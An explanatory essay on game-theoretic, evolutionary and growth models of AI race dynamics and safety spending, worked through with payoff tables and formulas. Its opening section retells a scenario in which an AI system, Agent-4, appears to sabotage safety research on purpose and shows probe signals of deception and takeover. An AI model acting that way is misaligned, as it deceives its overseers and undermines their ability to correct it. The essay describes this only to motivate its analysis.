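# Game-theoretic and evolutionary race models of AI safety investment, and their use in scenarios

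## What a race model is

A race model is a small mathematical game in which competing AI developers, which may be research teams, companies or states, choose how much safety to give up for speed. The first to build a powerful AI system gains a great deal. Taking fewer precautions gets a developer there sooner but raises the chance of a disaster. Safety investment is the time, money or compute that a developer puts into lowering that chance, even though doing so slows the developer down. The model is used to work out how much each developer will invest when its rivals face the same choice.

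Economists and AI safety researchers use these games to study when competition makes everyone careless. Scenario writers, who write timelines of how AI development might go, face the same question whenever someone in the story has to decide whether to slow down.

*AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, reaches that point in September 2027. OpenBrain, an American company, leads the world in AI. It is running 300,000 copies of its newest system, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 does better on some safety research tasks when noise disturbs its internal workings, as if it had been deliberately spoiling the results. Probes that look for thoughts of deception and takeover keep coming back positive. Because of these warning signs, the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the Chinese rival,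 is two months behind. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with more safety training and closer monitoring.

To write the next move, an author needs forecasts of chips and research automation, and also a view of how DeepCent would respond if OpenBrain stopped. The scenario puts DeepCent two months behind and, as of August, has AI speeding up research 10-fold on the Chinese side and 25-fold on the American side. Those figures don't settle how DeepCent would respond. It might stop too, since a rogue system would ruin China as well, or it might use the time to overtake. It might also not hear of the pause, or not believe it. OpenBrain's best move depends on which of these would happen, and DeepCent's leaders are also guessing about OpenBrain.

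That circularity makes it a question of strategy. *Game Theory*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this to distinguish game theory from decision theory. Decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature, so a farmer can weigh the odds of rain without considering what anyone expects him to do. Game theory deals with outcomes that depend on other people who are also reasoning about you.

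### The parts of the game

To turn the OpenBrain scene into a race model, a modeler has to specify six things that prose can leave vague.

Among developers, *AI 2027* is close to a two-player game. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind, so a pause depends on the restraint of several rivals rather than one.

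A race model also specifies what developers can choose. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each developer sets its level of care once, anywhere from none to total. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers play safe or unsafe at each step of a long race, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment. A model whose only options are "race" and "stop" cannot represent the chief executive's compromise.

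A race model gives each developer a payoff, which is a number, for every way the race can end. Payoffs represent what the developer wants, which may be profit for a company and something closer to survival for a state. OpenBrain's hardest payoff to estimate is probably the one for DeepCent winning without a catastrophe. If OpenBrain's leaders think that outcome is nearly as bad as a catastrophe, they have little to lose by risking one to win.

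Two rules connect the choices to the payoffs. The first determines who wins, or the odds of winning, and the second determines when a disaster happens and whom it affects.

Finally, a race model specifies what each developer knows: its own strength, its rivals' strength, and whether a rival that claims to have paused really has. By September 2027 in the story, American security measures have caught the last Chinese spy. This helps OpenBrain, but it would also make it hard for DeepCent to tell whether OpenBrain had really paused or was secretly continuing to race.

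### One table, two games

The smallest race model has two developers, two choices and four outcomes. The payoffs below come from the Internet Encyclopedia's example of the prisoner's dilemma, with the labels changed. In each cell, OpenBrain's payoff comes first and DeepCent's second.

| | DeepCent holds back | DeepCent races |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenBrain holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **OpenBrain races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

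A best reply is the choice that gives a developer the highest payoff against a given choice by its rival. If DeepCent holds back, OpenBrain gets 2 by holding back and 3 by racing. If DeepCent races, OpenBrain gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is the best reply either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The table is symmetric, so racing is dominant for DeepCent too.

Both developers therefore race, and each gets 1. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither developer gains by changing only its own choice. One that stopped racing alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 2, but that outcome is unstable because either could get 3 by racing alone. Promising not to race doesn't help, since each developer does best by breaking the promise whatever the other does. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty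 for racing or later dealings in which a developer that broke its promise would lose out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains a table with this ordering of payoffs to present the pro-racing view, which the paper then argues against.

The table leaves out the risk of disaster, though. Suppose that if one or both developers race, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that reduces every payoff to zero, and that mutual restraint carries no such risk. The lone racer's expected payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, and the expected payoff for mutual racing falls from 1 to 0.5. The payoffs for mutual restraint (2) and for showing restraint while the other developer races (0) stay the same.

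Racing is still the best reply to racing (0.5 against 0), but restraint is now the best reply to restraint (2 against 1.5). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, and mutual restraint is the better one for everybody. This is a stag hunt, named after a fable that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to Rousseau, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can desert to catch a hare alone. Some writers call it an "assurance" or "trust" game, because the remaining obstacle is doubt about whether the other hunter will cooperate.

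If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 2p and racing is worth 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p), or p + 0.5. Holding back is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. If the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent, p must be above 75 per cent. Racing is then what theorists call the risk-dominant equilibrium, the better choice for a developer that treats the rival's two options as equally likely. If the chance of disaster is below one in three, a developer that races alone expects more than the 2 it would get by holding back too, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

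The example is crude because it treats two racers as no more dangerous than one and mutual restraint as perfectly safe. But it does show that people who disagree about which game the AI race resembles may be disagreeing about a probability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, with recasting the race as a trust dilemma, arguing that racing maximises threats such as great-power war and loss of control. Someone who thinks those threats are remote will assign different payoffs and get the other game, without either side making a logical error.

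Public statements by AI leaders don't settle whether the AI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, and added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their answers fit both games, since in each a developer prefers a pause by all to a race by all. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a developer would keep racing if its rivals had certainly stopped and could not restart, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests a prisoner's dilemma, since in a stag hunt credible information about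 the rival would be enough. Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that AI executives and researchers want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, which perhaps suggests the same.

### Odds of winning, odds of disaster

A race model more detailed than a four-cell payoff table needs a formula for who wins. A contest function converts developers' efforts or arrival dates into their chances of winning. In the simplest version, a developer's chance is its own effort divided by the total effort, so a developer that puts in 3 units against a rival's 1 wins three times in four. A more general form, from the economist Gordon Tullock, first raises each effort to a power. With a power of 3, the same developer wins 27 times in 28. Armstrong and his co-authors used the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins.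 When developers are nearly level, a sharper contest increases how much a developer can improve its odds by cutting back slightly on safety, and race models are meant to measure this temptation.

Modellers usually represent the risk of disaster as a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding disaster over a period is e raised to minus the total hazard over that period. A constant hazard of 2 per cent a month adds up to 0.24 over a year, so the chance of avoiding disaster that year is e^(−0.24), or about 0.79, and the chance of disaster is about 21 per cent.

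The modeller also has to specify what creates the hazard. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when development ends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it lasts as long as capability is above a safety threshold, even during a pause. If OpenBrain stops work on a successor but leaves its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running, the danger is over under the first assumption but continues under the second until safety research catches up.

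Race models also differ in whom a disaster harms. A private risk is a disaster that harms only the careless developer, as when a company rushes out a faulty product and loses its business while its rivals carry on. A shared risk is a disaster that ends everyone's payoffs, as a takeover by Agent-4 would. A developer that holds back is still exposed to its rival's carelessness under shared risk, but under private risk its caution protects it, and it may even pick up the customers of a rival that fails.

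Private risk can still require game theory, because a developer that bears the whole cost of its own gamble does not necessarily gamble sensibly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a worked case that shows why. In each round, a player that is unsafe against a safe opponent earns 2.4, and the opponent earns 0.6. Two unsafe players earn 2 each, and two safe players earn 1 each. Unsafe play is dominant, and both players earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so a single round poses no dilemma (theorists call this ordering Deadlock).

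Over the whole race, however, an unsafe player may lose everything it has accumulated. Two players that are always safe expect a total payoff of 59 each, while two that are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. The totals are equal when the chance of loss is 9/68, about 13 per cent. Above that, both players would do better if both were safe, but the unsafe move still gives a higher payoff in every round. This is true even though one player's unsafe moves don't put the other's accumulated payoff at risk.

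### Where the models come from

Race models of AI safety descend from economic models of patent races. Around 1980, Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz described firms that choose how much to spend on research when only the first to succeed gets the patent, and Reinganum let firms adjust their spending as time passed without a discovery. Doraszelski (2003) calls several of these models memoryless because the time to success follows an exponential distribution, so what a firm has already learned does not affect its current effort.

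In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors objected that a contest in which no firm can ever pull ahead is hardly a race. In their model, past research counts, and a follower with almost as good a chance as the leader gives up unless it has some way to jump ahead. This result does not carry over to DeepCent without further argument, because a firm that drops out of a patent race saves its research budget, while a state that expects its rival to gain control of the future would still face the consequences after dropping out.

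None of these patent models included the possibility that the research itself could destroy the prize for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues made that possibility central to their 2013 model, published as a report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. From 2019, Han and colleagues replaced developers who calculate their best strategy with a population that copies whatever behaviour has been working well. In their main version, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The dynamic models of 2026 returned to firms that watch each other and respond. Fudenberg, by then at MIT, wrote two of them with Andrew Koh of Columbia. A firm that stops can never restart in the July model, but it can pause and resume at will in the September one.

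## How compute and growth models treat safety

Scenario writers who need a date for superintelligence usually use a takeoff model, which converts computing power and research automation into a path of AI capability over time. Economists use planner models, in which one decision-maker weighs growth against the risk of catastrophe. Both describe in more detail than most race models how fast AI might improve or how much the improvement would be worth. How useful they would be to OpenBrain's leaders in September 2027 depends on whether a model has more than one developer, whether anyone in it can spend on safety, and whether anyone responds to a rival.

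### Models that produce dates

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) is the forerunner of the current models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how it works. Davidson first estimated the computing power needed to train artificial general intelligence, then divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks. The key number is the gap in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. A small gap means a fast takeoff because, as AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and software becomes more efficient, which brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner.

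Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own parameters and summarises 10,000 random draws of the parameter values. Readers who think the dates are too early can raise the compute requirement to get later ones. But the steps above are all technical, and they don't include anyone slowing down because a rival has, or moving researchers from capability to safety.

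The AI Futures Project published its own model on 31 December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it outputs dates for capability milestones such as the Automated Coder (full automation of coding) and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project adds its own judgments about rivals and risk, as in a 2026 worked example with three frontier companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes these numbers as judgments and uses them as inputs to a model that combines a takeoff with a race. OpenBrain's leaders could use a date for the Automated Coder to estimate roughly when they would face their hard decision, but not to predict how DeepCent would respond to it.

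Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the chain from compute to the whole economy. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. A single social planner chooses how much to save and invest to maximise the discounted value of a representative household's consumption. This objective has no term for catastrophe. If a user added safety spending to the model, the planner would set it to zero, because it would reduce consumption and bring no benefit.

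Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* gives the model's growth rates while automation is under way as 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent, or 6 to 60 per cent a year. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI calls these conditional forecasts and advises readers to trust the general dynamics more than the numbers.

GATE has an optional add-on for externalities, but it has the opposite effect to a race. AI research benefits people who didn't pay for it, so investors who ignore those benefits build AI too slowly. In race models, developers go too fast because they ignore the hazard externality, the part of the risk they add that falls on others. A GATE user can also cap large training runs or tax hardware and see how growth changes. However, the cap always holds because the model has no lab that could evade it and no second government that could refuse it.

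The limitations listed in *GATE* include the absence of strategic behaviour, such as decisions to withhold or speed up the release of new capabilities. Epoch AI also warns that assuming coordinated investment may misstate the pace of progress. It chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about the market for AI, and it puts versions with market competition first among its directions for future work.

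### When one planner would stop

GATE's planner never has a reason to stop, but the planner in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) does, because each year of using an advanced AI carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Using the AI also makes consumption per person grow at a rate g each year. The planner chooses only T, the number of years to use it. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors keep the higher consumption for good.

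The planner wants to maximise e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility, or benefit, that a person gets from consumption c, and being dead has a utility of zero. One more year of AI costs δ × u(c) in expected lost life. It adds g × c × u′(c) in growth, where u′(c) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans it is about 6, since a typical estimate puts a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. With logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, c × u′(c) equals 1, so the rule simplifies to stopping when the utility of consumption equals growth divided by risk.

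Suppose growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, so that g/δ is 10. Utility has to rise from 6 to 10, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption (e⁴) if utility is logarithmic. That increase takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. The planner therefore accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction to achieve that increase.

With these values, the stopping time is T = 1/δ − 60, which is extremely sensitive to the annual risk, δ. At 1.5 per cent a year, the planner stops after less than 7 years, and at 2 per cent it never starts. At half a per cent, the planner continues for 140 years and accepts a total risk of about 50 per cent, so the technology is more likely to kill everyone even though it is safer in any given year. Jones calls his risk figures of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate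 the trade-off.

The shape of the utility function matters just as much. The parameter γ measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, but economists often assume it is higher. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and the value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 per cent, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

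With such a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. In a second version of the model, where AI brings a one-off risk, a planner with a γ of 2 would accept at most a 7 per cent chance of extinction in return for it. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. If AI that delivers 10 per cent growth also halves the normal death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 5 to 29 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Two people who agree about the danger of AI may therefore disagree about whether to stop developing it if only one of them expects it to cure cancer.

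Jones's model does not include safety spending, since δ is a fixed number. Jones notes that investment in safety could lower δ, and that waiting might then be the best policy. He leaves aside how anyone could shut AI down. A 2024 LessWrong post, *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, uses the same framework and calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!"

### When the planner can buy safety

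In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) treats safety spending as the choice variable. Jones starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of that is worth spending depends on how much risk the spending removes.

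In the model, the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. N people each spend x, so the result depends on the total, Nx. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people alive today. If the planner also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

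These inputs are guesses too, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The best amount therefore depends heavily on whether safety research works, which neither this model nor most race models can establish.

### Having a technology and advancing it

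Both of Jones's papers leave out the danger of technology that already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. A world in which many people can engineer pathogens has state risk even if all research stops. The same distinction separates Fudenberg and Koh's July model from their September model.

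If all the risk is state risk, slowing down may be a mistake. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous period of technological development with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year. If that takes 20 years, the chance of disaster is about 18 per cent. Doubling the speed shortens the period to 10 years and lowers the chance to under 10 per cent. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the hazard would continue for ever.

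The argument holds only if the world is safer after the dangerous period. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it is, because a planner gives up consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society adopts risky technology because it badly needs the income, while a rich one has more to lose and can afford precautions. The hazard therefore rises and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for pollution and income. In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival starts at about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 of a percentage point.

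The effect of faster progress on transition risk depends on how the hazard responds to speed. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, and precautions are held fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each stage of development. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, the two effects cancel, and risk depends on how far development goes, not how fast. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard. When there is only transition risk, a complete halt is the safest policy. But in the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that some risky technology probably exists already, and they find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero.

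For AI, this means that speed alone does not make a race dangerous. But the favourable results assume that all technology speeds up together and that a planner sets the precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while precautions keep improving on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival falls from above zero to zero. A race is closer to this example, and probably worse, because developers cut precautions to go faster. In a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter made the related objection that fear of falling behind a rival can push a society to pursue dangerous technology however rich it is, in which case wealth alone won't reduce the hazard.

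### Adding a second developer

In each of these growth models, one party decides for everyone:

| Model | Chance of disaster | Safety spending | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | None | None | One planner |
| Jones, on when to stop | Fixed by assumption | None | One planner |
| Jones, on how much to spend | Falls with spending | Chosen | One representative person |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Depends on technology, speed and precautions | Consumption given up | One planner |

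Jones's stopping problem can be extended to two developers. Either can run the AI, neither can stop the other, and a disaster kills everybody, whoever causes it. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent and growth of 10 per cent, a developer with logarithmic utility wants to continue for 40 years, while one with a γ of 2 wants to stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. The second developer can stop its own work then, but the first carries on and exposes both to a total risk of 33 per cent. The less cautious developer therefore determines how long both are exposed. The same happens if they share the same values but one estimates the yearly risk at 1 per cent and the other at 2 per cent.

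Even if developers agree on everything, they may not stop when the planner would. A developer that continues after its rival has stopped can take the rival's customers, so its gain may be larger than the growth a planner would count. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, Jones's planner never starts the AI. But if racing would raise a developer's own consumption by 15 per cent a year, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 7.5, which is above the threshold of 6. With logarithmic utility, that developer would run the AI for ten years, at a total risk of 18 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that two competing firms push the technology at least as far as a lone firm would.

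Safety spending has a similar problem. In the second of Jones's models, every dollar spent on safety protects everyone. If that world were divided into two equal countries that chose separately and counted only their own people's lives, each would get half the benefit of its spending. This would affect its choice in the same way as halving the value of a life, which Jones reports lowers the best amount from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of GDP. With five equal countries, the same equation gives zero, although all five would be better off if they all spent. Jones doesn't model separate countries, but he mentions the "huge externalities" of what AI labs do and says that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

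Compute and growth models can provide estimates that race models lack. The earlier table for OpenBrain and DeepCent used invented payoffs of 0 to 3, with no dates attached. A takeoff model can estimate how much capability a two-month lead represents, which matters a great deal if AI is speeding up research 25-fold. GATE gives a rough estimate of the economic prize, and Jones's value of a year of life makes it possible to compare that prize with a risk of death.

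Planner models also provide a standard for judging whether developers race too fast. Gan compares racing with the pace that would be best for the labs jointly, but notes that this pace is not the best for society because it leaves out gains to consumers and losses to everyone outside the labs. A planner who counted people outside the labs would probably want more caution than the labs' joint optimum, though one who expected AI to extend those people's lives might want less.

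## The one-shot race

In their precipice model, Armstrong and colleagues calculate how careful developers will be if they all choose their levels of safety once, simultaneously.

### The rules

Each of n developers has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner switches on its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

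A developer gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a developer doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out developers who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Complete safety lowers a developer's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. If µ is 0.1, the weakest possible developer can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. If µ is 10, reducing safety rarely changes who wins.

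Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, and they imagine developers getting there by a ratchet, with each one trimming its safety a little in response to the others. Suppose a developer lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. It will now win some races that it would have narrowly lost. Winning is worth s and letting a similarly careful rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so each of those races brings a gain of es. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in every race it was going to win anyway. In equilibrium the two balance:

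extra chance of winning × es = ε × chance of winning

The three versions of the model differ in what developers know when they make this calculation.

### Three states of knowledge

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all developers are in the same position and choose the same s. Each wins with probability 1/n, and lowering s by ε adds ε/µ to that probability. The balance is then es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it.

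Now suppose each developer knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if the other n − 1 are all weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Stronger developers are also more careful in this version, so they spend part of their advantage on safety and the scores end up closer together than the capabilities. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, a cut of ε takes a developer past rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than it is. Its extra chance of winning is therefore

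ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′)µ^(n−1))

Substituting this into the balance and cancelling common terms gives es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). The line s = kx solves this equation when ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1). Safety is therefore s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone's capability is public, only the top two developers matter. If the leader has a capability advantage of L and chooses safety s, the second developer must set its own safety just below s − L to overtake it. Winning that way is worth about s − L to the second developer, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal at s = L/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety. Any more would give the second developer a reason to overtake it, and the leader has no reason to choose less.

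Suppose OpenBrain leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. OpenBrain chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. DeepCent could overtake by setting its own safety just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3. Letting OpenBrain win gives DeepCent an expected payoff of 0.3 (half of 0.6), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity were 1, OpenBrain's safety would drop to 0.3.

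To get the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's risk over all the capabilities that developers might draw:

| What developers know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster at low µ | Chance of disaster at high µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0, from µ = en |
| Their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n), from µ = en − e + 1 |
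| Everyone's | L/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n), from µ = e |

Some values from these formulas:

| Developers (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

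As expected, lower enmity and a higher µ both reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, joint projects and mergers. They think the technology mostly determines µ, though funders could favour lines of research where recklessness gives little advantage.

### When five developers are safer than two

Five developers run a slightly lower risk than two when enmity is 0.5, µ is 4 and knowledge is private. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak developers take risks in this case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

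Adding rivals also has an effect in the other direction, because it makes every developer less careful at any given capability. The threshold for complete safety is a capability of 1.5 with two developers and 3 with five. As a result, the winner takes some risk in 24 per cent of races with five developers, against 14 per cent with two. But the best of five is usually not far below its threshold, so when it does take a risk, the chance of disaster averages one in six, against one in three with two developers. The overall chance of disaster is therefore 4.0 per cent with five developers and 4.7 per cent with two.

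The difference grows as capability matters more. When µ is 8, the risk is about 1.2 per cent with two developers and 0.1 per cent with five. With public knowledge, adding developers does not lower the risk, because it makes a close second more likely.

### Why knowing more is dangerous

The model's best-known result is that information raises the risk. With two developers, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, both choose full safety when they have no information, because each has an even chance of winning and cutting safety would put that good prospect at risk.

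Once developers know their own capability, a weak one has much less to lose by taking risks. At a capability of 0.4, it wins only one race in five, so it cuts its safety to 0.2. Strong developers then have to cut safety too. Scores now run from 0 to 1 instead of covering a range of 2, so a small cut in safety moves a developer past twice as many rivals as before. Even a developer with a capability of 1.8, which wins nine races in ten, lowers its safety to 0.9.

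Going from private to public knowledge works differently. With an enmity of 1, the private rule is x/n, which is also the average lead that a developer of capability x will have if it wins. A developer that knows only its own capability therefore bases its safety on its expected lead, while one that knows everyone's uses its actual lead. Average safety would be the same in both cases if safety had no maximum. But suppose a developer's lead is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If it doesn't know which, it plans for a lead of 1 and is completely safe. If it knows, it chooses 0.5 in the close race and 1 in the easy one, so its average safety is only 0.75, because the extra lead in the easy race can't raise safety above 1. In the example with a µ of 2, this cap accounts for the whole difference between 33 and 42 per cent.

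The difference is larger when µ is large. With private knowledge, the race is dangerous only if all n developers are weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ^n, whereas with public knowledge it is dangerous whenever the top two are close, and that probability falls only in proportion to 1/µ. With µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, two developers run a risk of 1.3 per cent under private knowledge and 9.7 per cent under public knowledge.

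At low enmity, public knowledge can be the safer of the two, as the last row of the table shows. Armstrong and colleagues note this, and they recommend sharing information when enmity and µ are both low and keeping it secret when either is higher. They also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The choice of a uniform distribution matters most to the effect of adding developers. The rule for public knowledge, L/e, doesn't depend on the distribution, but the size of a typical lead does. Under a uniform distribution no developer can exceed µ, so additional developers crowd together just below it. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so going from two developers to five halves it.

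If capability instead follows an exponential distribution, which has no maximum and allows for a few exceptionally capable developers, the top developer's average lead over the second does not depend on the number of developers. When average capability is 1, as it is when µ is 2, and enmity is 1, the risk with public knowledge is 37 per cent for two, five or fifty developers. If developers have no information about capability, the risk is zero for any number of them.

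So adding developers is dangerous if they are all near the same limit. That may describe AI companies that buy the same chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. It fits less well if one of them can pull far ahead by automating its own research, as OpenBrain does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models only two players and relies on Armstrong and colleagues when it expects that a moratorium would be rational in fewer cases with more players. That expectation would need checking against a long-tailed distribution. The paper also conjectures that uncertainty about who is ahead makes a moratorium more stable.

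The information result depends more on how safety is subtracted from capability. In the score c − s, each step towards complete safety lowers the score by the same amount, whereas in practice the first precautions probably lower it little and the last ones much more. Armstrong and colleagues don't try this, but their method works just as well with a score of c − s², where a safety level of one half lowers the score by only a quarter of a point. For two developers with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is then 29 per cent if nobody's capability is known, 35 per cent if developers know only their own, and 28 per cent if everything is public.

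Full information is now slightly safer than the other cases, because close races have become less dangerous. A lead of 0.25 supports a safety of 0.5 instead of 0.25. One plausible change to the penalty for safety is therefore enough to overturn the claim that ignorance is best. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues appropriately write that the model points the way to safer development "should these results persist in more realistic models".

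The third assumption is that developers choose once and at the same time. OpenBrain and DeepCent could each slow down after seeing the other do so, but developers in a one-shot race can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh modeled two firms that set their speed at every date, and found that at intermediate levels of danger, both racing and holding back to the pace of safety research can be equilibria. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make holding back harder to sustain in their model, which is the opposite of what the one-shot race suggests about secrecy.

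Whether the threat of a catastrophe deters developers depends on which decision is being modeled. In the one-shot race, the winner's own precautions determine whether the catastrophe happens, so the threat restrains the winner. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers instead decide when to deploy. The catastrophe hits them all equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between deploying now and waiting, and making it worse doesn't slow anyone down.

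### Promising to share the prize

If enmity drives the risk, an agreement that makes losing less painful should reduce it. A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a commitment by AI companies to give away much of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the precipice model.

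They use two new quantities. The pledged windfall, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, d, measures how much less a firm values the donated money than money it keeps, from 0 (no less) to 1 (it might as well be a disaster). With the clause, a safe win is worth 1 − τd. The payoffs then have the same form as before, except that enmity has shrunk to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

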